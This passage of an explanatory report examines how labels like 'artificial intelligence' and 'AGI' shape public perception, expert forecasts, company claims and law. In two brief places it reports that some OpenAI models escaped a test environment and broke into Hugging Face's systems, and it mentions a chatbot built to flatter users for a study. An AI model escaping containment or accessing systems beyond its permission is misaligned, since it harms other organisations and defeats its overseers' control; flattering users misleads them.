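| Who decides | Evaluating Chris's calls | Assigning him a part to check |
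|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

AI came last in the first column, more than a point below the statistical model. It should have come near the top if the word "intelligence" made people trust machines too much. In the second column AI scored 0.34 higher than the statistical model, but with groups of this size that difference could be chance. When people read "artificial intelligence", they seem to think of a capable machine, but one they don't want judging employees. These experiments took place before ChatGPT, and people's associations with the name have probably changed since.

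### Human-like wording

Other experiments keep the name and change the description. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of imaginary products, such as two tutoring apps, and asked which they would trust more. One description in each pair used human-like language and the other avoided it. Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description.

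The wording closest to "intelligent" was a partial exception. In the first round, some descriptions used verbs like "know" and "decide" to present the product as something that thinks. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, people chose these versions 363 times out of 642, or 57%, where an even split would be 50%. Inie and colleagues then used this kind of wording for different products, in case the products had affected the first result. They concluded that the combination of product and wording mattered more than human-like wording alone.

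In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) used scenarios that described AI in cars as either "trustworthy", a word usually applied to people, or "reliable", which also suits machines. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI or how confident they felt about using it.

The most thorough test is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), in which 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues also wrote articles in the same two styles about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and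 products.

They used Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to detect an effect. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The measures included whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, and who was to blame when it caused harm.

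To check whether one reading session can change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the participants articles warning of catastrophe. These readers came away with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less faith in safety testing. So one session can change people's views, but a text's claims seem to matter far more than whether it uses verbs that normally describe people.

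In the study, both versions of the articles on language models used the term "AI", so the experiment couldn't detect any effect of that name. It also couldn't measure the effects of reading such language every day for years. Hou and colleagues note that even a small shift could matter across a whole population.

### Messages and metaphors

A larger change in the message does have an effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 people watched either a five-minute video presenting LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated how much LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, including remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second experiment with 604 people nine months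 later had the same result.

This doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues, who tried to change only the words and keep the claims the same. The companion video made a claim about what LLMs are by describing them as possible social partners with intentions of their own.

Surveys also show that people's ideas about AI can change a good deal while its name stays the same. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They used a language model to estimate how human-like each metaphor was, by checking whether "he" or "she" fitted better than "it". "AI is a teacher" scores high because "he is a teacher" sounds much more natural than "it is a teacher". Over the period, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer.

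The question used the word "AI" throughout, so the word can't explain the change. The spread of chatbots is a more likely cause. The metaphors and the scores based on them accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

Labels on AI systems do little unless they are specific. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot built to flatter them. Labeling it as AI changed none of the measured opinions of it. Labels warning of flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

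### What experts forecast

Wording makes a much bigger difference when it changes the question. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

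An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task a surgeon does, including deciding what to do next, they can do the surgeon's job. The second date should therefore be about the same as the first or earlier, but it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of experts are unlikely to explain the gap.

The word "task" may bring to mind something short and well defined, such as reading a scan, while "occupation" suggests years of responsibility for patients. The researchers asked about occupations had also just been thinking about particular jobs. Whatever the reason, a headline that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 depended on which question the journalist chose.

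These forecasts are now out of date. In the previous year's survey the dates were 2060 and 2164, so they moved 13 and 48 years earlier in a single year, and AI has changed a great deal since 2023. But the gap between the answers to the two questions is still a good reason to ask what "AGI" means in any forecast.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People might give that answer for different reasons. One might think current methods are close to their limit, another that AGI requires a body, and a third that current methods will succeed after a few additions that go beyond "scaling up". These three people would make quite different predictions about what the next model can do.

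### Naming programs after mental powers

Researchers can also mislead themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that programmers named parts of their programs after the mental powers they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what he set out to show. McDermott advised him to rename it G0034 and see whether he could still convince himself or anyone else that it understood anything.

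One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, an early puzzle-solving program by Newell, Simon and a colleague. He thought the name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. The word "General" was misleading because the program was much narrower than its name suggested.

McDermott's renaming test works well when a procedure's name is the only reason to think it understands anything, but less well for a system that people can try out. GPT-6 Astra would still learn unfamiliar games if it were renamed G0034. McDermott was also reporting what he had seen among colleagues, while the experiments on labels tested the public. Langer and colleagues suggest that people trained in computer science might react less to a name, because they know that several names can refer to the same thing, or more, because they know the technical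 differences between the terms.

### Withdrawing the word after a success

People also do the opposite and stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes a friend of its author, who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. It also reports cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" to keep humans distinct, and downgrade whatever machines have mastered to a mechanical skill.

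When people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence because a machine can do it, they are sometimes being unfair to machines, but they can also be responding sensibly to evidence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion without any such wider ability, so people were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines.

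One way to tell the two cases apart is to check whether the other abilities people expected to come with the skill appeared. With LLMs, many of them did, since a model that passes a law exam can usually also explain a poem, plan a holiday and fix a program. This makes the claim that passing exams never needed intelligence harder to defend than the same claim about chess, though people who make it can still point to missing abilities.

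According to Musser, researchers used to redefine the border between machines and people with each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it.

### What companies mean by AGI

In this report, general intelligence still means the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet that definition, a system must perform at a high level across a broad range of paid work, but it doesn't have to be able to learn a new task.

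Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to this definition in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She points out that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If the work a system does well became more valuable, the system could therefore move closer to AGI without changing. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools.

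A third definition was based on profit. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had agreed to consider AGI achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors about $100 billion in profit. A program that only designed drugs could meet that condition, while a system that could do everything people do might not if competitors sold something similar at cost.

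Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI because their contract depended on it. Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology was to last until OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to announce it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Scientific American reports that the companies changed the agreement in October 2025 to require a panel of experts to verify any such announcement and to let Microsoft keep rights to later models until 2032.

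By September 2026 the contract no longer depended on the word. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term, which OpenAI can now use without consequence.

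OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, according to Information Age. In *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, the Chinese journalist 龙玥 reports that he said in another podcast interview that summer that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold. A poorly defined term can't have a clear threshold, so at most one of these remarks can be taken at face value.

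If Brockman uses "AGI" to mean only broad ability, Astra is a strange place to begin the era, because Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first LLMs. If he uses the charter's meaning, his claim needs evidence about most paid work. OpenAI did present some evidence about office work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer software, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. That is impressive, but Astra still missed more than a quarter of the available score, and much valuable work doesn't happen on a computer.

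Listeners could easily take the term to mean more than either of these. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or a machine that is conscious or has a soul. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term popular, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident somebody would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra couldn't.

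### Claims that regulators can check

Some companies have claimed to have AI when they had little or none. Langer and colleagues mention a 2019 report that 40% of European "AI startups" didn't use AI. They suggest that the name attracts such companies because people associate it with complexity and great potential.

American regulators and prosecutors have acted on several such claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of making false statements about their use of AI. Later that year the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, took action against DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The company hadn't tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and it agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 prosecutors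 charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

In these cases, the regulators asked whether the software existed, whether it did what the company said, and whether anyone had tested it. None of those questions required a definition of intelligence. "Robot lawyer" was specific enough to check, because investigators could compare the product with a lawyer. It would be much harder to bring a case against "Welcome to the AGI era", because no agreed test could show it to be false.

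### Whether sceptical words mislead too

Grand names can raise expectations too high, but a modest name might make people expect too little. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July 2026 OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Someone who thinks of Astra as a text predictor, and of text predictors as harmless, won't expect it to break into a computer network.

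Langer and colleagues' results give this worry some support. People thought a "sophisticated statistical model" was less capable than an "artificial intelligence", yet trusted it more to evaluate an employee. Replacing "AI" with a technical term therefore wouldn't necessarily make people more careful. A firm that wanted staff to accept software that scored their phone calls might do better to call the same software a statistical model.

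Explaining how an AI system works may do more good than renaming it. In the experiments by Chen, Kim and colleagues, the video that presented LLMs as machines explained how they generate text. People who watched it were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, even though it didn't significantly change which mental capacities they thought LLMs had.

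## Whether to keep one word or use several

Renaming AI might do little for the public, but a misleading term can do harm even among experts. Until 2022, doctors called two unrelated conditions diabetes. People with diabetes mellitus have too much sugar in their blood, while people with diabetes insipidus lose too much water because of a problem with a hormone. Hospital staff sometimes confused the two and withheld the drug that patients with diabetes insipidus needed, and some of those patients died. An international group of specialists therefore renamed diabetes insipidus after the hormone. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes mellitus also need different treatment, but one name with a number after it works well for them because they have so much in common, including the damage they do to eyes and kidneys.

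The same test applies to "intelligence", which is worth splitting into separate terms if its senses support different predictions or decisions. Narrow competence and general intelligence (the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals) clearly need separate terms, because someone who hears that a program is good at chess should not assume it can do anything else. It is less clear whether we need separate terms for intelligence in people and in broadly capable machines.

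### Separate words for people and machines

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, argued that ChatGPT and similar systems can act successfully, and learn to act better, without being intelligent. A sea wave also changes things, but it can't learn to change them differently. People had previously seen this kind of agency only in living things, or imagined it in gods and spirits. Floridi thinks AI has separated it from intelligence, because LLMs work on the form of a text, not its meaning.

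*Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a lecture announcement from Moritz College of Law, explains that the speaker would stop debating whether AI "really" thinks and instead ask what kind of agents these systems are and what their growing presence requires of us. He thinks the word "intelligence" leads people to ask the wrong question.

Some of Floridi's evidence is out of date. In early 2023 ChatGPT couldn't work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and he took this as a sign that it understood nothing. The best models now get almost all easy logic questions right. If "without intelligence" implies that models will make mistakes like that one, the prediction has been poor. If it means only that models lack understanding, no test score could count against it, but it also doesn't help predict what a model will do. It might still affect decisions about blame, since there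 is little point in punishing something that understands nothing. But people already make those decisions without denying intelligence. For example, no court would convict a five-year-old, however intelligent she was.

"Agency" is also unclear, so Floridi's proposal replaces one disputed word with another. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that it means different things in different branches of AI, and proposes minimum requirements for an agent plus separate ratings for qualities such as autonomy and goal complexity. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also treats agency as central to how intelligence develops in both machines and nature, which would make agency and intelligence hard to separate.

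Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject "agent" as well. They compare large models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. The price of copper summarises many facts about mines and factories, so a buyer can act on those facts without knowing any of them. Similarly, a large model summarises an enormous body of text and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, explains that a technology is cultural if it changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did.

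In their view, talk of intelligent machines distracts people from questions that social scientists know how to study, such as whether these models will make culture more uniform and how the companies that own them will share the profits with the people who wrote the text they were trained on. Societies eventually created libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banks, and they may need to create new institutions for large models too.

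On this proposal, Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, because developers train them to do well on average. That is a useful warning, though GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against it. Some models also do things that a library catalogue can't. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers.

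Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, repeated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But the categories can overlap. An interpreter passes on other people's ideas and a civil servant is part of a bureaucracy, yet both are intelligent. Large models could likewise be cultural technologies and still have general intelligence.

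In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam doubt that "intelligence" refers to one thing even in people. They think it is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped human ancestors survive. People who noticed which of their neighbours had found a way to deal with leopards could copy them, so humans evolved to pay attention when someone solves a problem unexpectedly well. On this account, intelligence depends on the observer, as beauty does, and specifically on the observer's surprise.

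Desmond and Haslam give the example of California ground squirrels, which look clever when they chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent. A squirrel that freezes in front of a car looks stupid, although freezing is a fixed response that usually hides it from predators. Desmond and Haslam think that applying the word "intelligence" to animals and machines leads people to make two mistakes. People assume that a sea otter that uses tools can probably count and plan as well, because those skills develop together in children. They also overlook ways of succeeding that are nothing like their own.

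The first disadvantage is real, and the bar exam headlines come from the same mistake. The argument about surprise is less convincing. People aren't surprised when Magnus Carlsen wins a chess game, but they don't think he is less intelligent as a result. People may also have evolved to notice ripe fruit because noticing it was useful, but ripeness is still a property of the fruit. If the traits were fully independent, psychologists wouldn't find a positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others.

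*AI and Consciousness* (2026) also says that shared words can make people and AI look more alike than they are, and so discourage research into how AI really works. This can happen, but it isn't inevitable. Lindsey and colleagues said that Claude "adds" numbers, and still found that it doesn't use the method people say they use.

### One word with better measurement

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that "more intelligent" should mean the same in "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one" as in "she is more intelligent than he". Otherwise one word names two concepts, though the paper accepts that this can be harmless. Computer scientists measure the complexity of an algorithm by the time or memory it needs, and often measure that of a neural network by its number of layers. Both uses are productive, but comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether an algorithm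 is more complex than a network. Comparing a child, a crow and an LLM requires a measure that applies to all three, and it is convenient to have one word for what that measure captures.

A common vocabulary can also help people notice similarities. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found that certain brain cells in monkeys respond to unexpected rewards much as an error signal does in a computer learning method. The match would have been harder to spot if the word "learning" had applied only to animals. Figdor's case for literal psychological language depends on shared structures like this one.

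Using separate words can also settle by definition a dispute that evidence ought to settle. In the Long Now Foundation's *Life Intelligence Consciousness*, Agüera y Arcas objects to critics who put "intelligence" in scare quotes and hold that a model can only imitate an intelligent being, whatever it does. Someone who assumes this may not take a capable system seriously enough. Adding an adjective is a milder way to mark a difference, as "strange" does in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

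Keeping the word makes most sense if researchers can measure what it refers to. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, producing outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and the planning and self-control that psychologists call executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. The paper proposes testing each AI system on every faculty with private tests, and giving the same tests under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Each system would then have a percentile for each faculty. For example, it might do better than 99% of people at reasoning but only 30% at attention.

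A profile gives each faculty its own score, so researchers don't have to decide how to weight the faculties, as they would for a single total. Burnell and colleagues also make the testable prediction that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. But good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and self-awareness were still largely missing in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that scores would also depend on the software around a model, as they do in the ARC games. Scoring by percentile among school graduates also doesn't help researchers assess animals such as crows.

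### Replacing the word

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), keeps the term AGI but classifies systems mainly by breadth and level. Its grid has two columns, narrow and general, and six rows, one for each level.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software |
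| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

Morris and colleagues put the 2023 version of ChatGPT at level 1 in the general column and left every higher level empty. The grid prevents the most common confusion, because readers who see Deep Blue labelled "exceptional narrow AI" won't expect it to be able to hold a conversation.

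A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so by its performance it belongs at level 5. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0 because they don't count it as AI, but nothing in the grid explains why not. Deciding what counts as AI raises the old question of what makes a machine intelligent.

"General" is unclear too. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, how many a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. Suppose a model reaches the 50th percentile on 85 of 100 tasks. It counts as competent AGI if the pass mark is 80 tasks, but only as emerging if the pass mark is 90. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that there is also no agreed procedure for changing the tests or levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose several levels of generality in place of two columns. According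 to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), these levels are based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This makes the scale finer, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

That choice depends partly on values. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that "intelligence", like "health", is used both to describe something and to express approval of it. Morris and colleagues don't require physical tasks, for example, so a system could reach the top of the general column without being able to turn a patient over in bed. More precise definitions won't settle whether that matters.

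Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop evaluating intelligence and evaluate generality. They found that models with higher scores on ARC puzzles weren't reliably the ones whose answers people preferred. They define a model's generality as its expected score,

E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(t),

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability of meeting that task. (They write it for infinitely many tasks as well.)

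To show that this needs no hidden property called intelligence, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first works to improve average performance across all three sports. The second concentrates on handball and badminton, and that robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three, which they say cannot capture the sports' conflicting demands. They conclude that the first engineer succeeds without a fixed list of tasks or a hidden ability.

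But the first engineer also has a list, of only three sports, and the robot might be hopeless at others, such as golf. The robots' ranking also depends on how likely each sport is. Suppose one robot scores 1 at handball and 0.2 at the other two sports, while another scores 0.5 at all three. If the sports are equally likely, the all-rounder wins by 0.5 to 0.47. If handball comes up 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the specialist wins by 0.68 to 0.5. Legg and Hutter's formula had the same weakness, except that its rankings depended on program lengths instead of probabilities.

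Dhar and colleagues go on to say that an average isn't enough, and give a second measure of generality. They plot a model's success rate, ψ, against the difficulty of the task, h, and calculate the spread S from

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Generality is then 1/S. They want to reward a model that handles everything up to some difficulty and then fails cleanly, but the formula doesn't do this. For a model that solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond it, S² is H³/12. Its generality is therefore 3.46 if H is 1, and only 0.43 if H is 4, so the model that can do more counts as less general. A better formula could fix this. Even so, one paper has given "generality" two meanings that can rank models in opposite orders.

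They also argue that the word "intelligence" adds nothing if overlapping demands between tasks can explain why scores correlate. Thomson made this point about people long ago, and it is a good one, but the correlations are just as useful for predicting how a model will do on a task it hasn't been tested on.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, do not think the word "general" makes the meaning clearer. They list eight meanings that researchers give it, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, coping with data unlike the training data, and doing something that surprises people. They describe "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend pursuing many specific goals and involving more people in choosing them. *Stop Saying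 "AI"* (2026) gives similar advice about military technology, where an objection to one kind of system may not apply to another.

A specific goal, such as transcribing medical consultations in Welsh with fewer than 2% of the words wrong, removes almost all the ambiguity but covers nothing else. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that without a clear notion of intelligence, evaluation may break up into separate tasks and research programmes whose results don't build on each other. A regulator worried about what a new model might be able to do can't list the tasks in advance.

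Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of these problems, but they argue that "intelligence" and "generality" have such attractive associations that the words will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. This is a claim about the effects of labels, which the experiments so far have found to be mostly small.

### Definitions in European law

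The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, had to specify which products it covers even though philosophers had not agreed on what intelligence is. It defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that may adapt after deployment. For "explicit or implicit objectives", the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

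The definition uses the word "intelligence" only in the name of the thing it defines. The important word is "infers". According to the Act's introductory notes, inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and software that only carries out rules written by people is excluded. This leaves a weak notion of intelligence that concerns how software works rather than how clever it is. An image labeller counts as an AI system even if it labels images badly. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give an example of software outside the definition, a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by rules of thumb without learning from data, and Deep Blue fits that description.

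The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. This definition depends on both breadth of tasks and level of performance, but the Act sets no number of tasks and no standard of competence. It exempts models still in research or development before they reach the market.

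Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The amount of computing doesn't measure breadth or competence, so the guidelines allow exceptions for large models that are narrow. The threshold is still good enough for the law because a company can calculate that amount before release and use it to determine whether it must document the model and publish a summary of its training data.

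### One sentence rewritten

"This model is more intelligent than most doctors" could mean many things. Here is what it might become under each proposal.

| Proposal | Rewritten sentence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi | It handles medical questions more successfully than most doctors, without understanding them. | Poor results, or proof that it understands |
| Farrell and colleagues | It gives people better access to what doctors have written than most doctors do. | Patients finding out more from a doctor |
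| Desmond and Haslam | Its answers impress us more than most doctors' answers do. | Our getting used to it |
| Burnell and colleagues | It scores higher than most doctors on tests of all ten faculties. | A lower score on any one of them |
| Morris and colleagues | It is at least a competent narrow AI for medicine. | Results below the median doctor's |
| Dhar and colleagues | Its average score on this mix of medical tasks is higher than most doctors'. | Lower scores, or a different mix |
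| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | It spots sepsis in this hospital's records earlier than most of its doctors do. | One trial at the hospital |
| EU AI Act | It is a general-purpose AI model. | Too little breadth or competence |

The sentence about sepsis is the weakest claim and the easiest to check. The one about ten faculties is the strongest, and it could be false of a model that diagnoses better than any doctor but is poor at social cognition. The European version doesn't mention doctors. Desmond and Haslam's sentence can become false even if the model doesn't change, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to buy one.

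A patient at home deciding whether to follow the model's advice needs another statement, about how people like them fare when they use the model. Bean and colleagues tested this.
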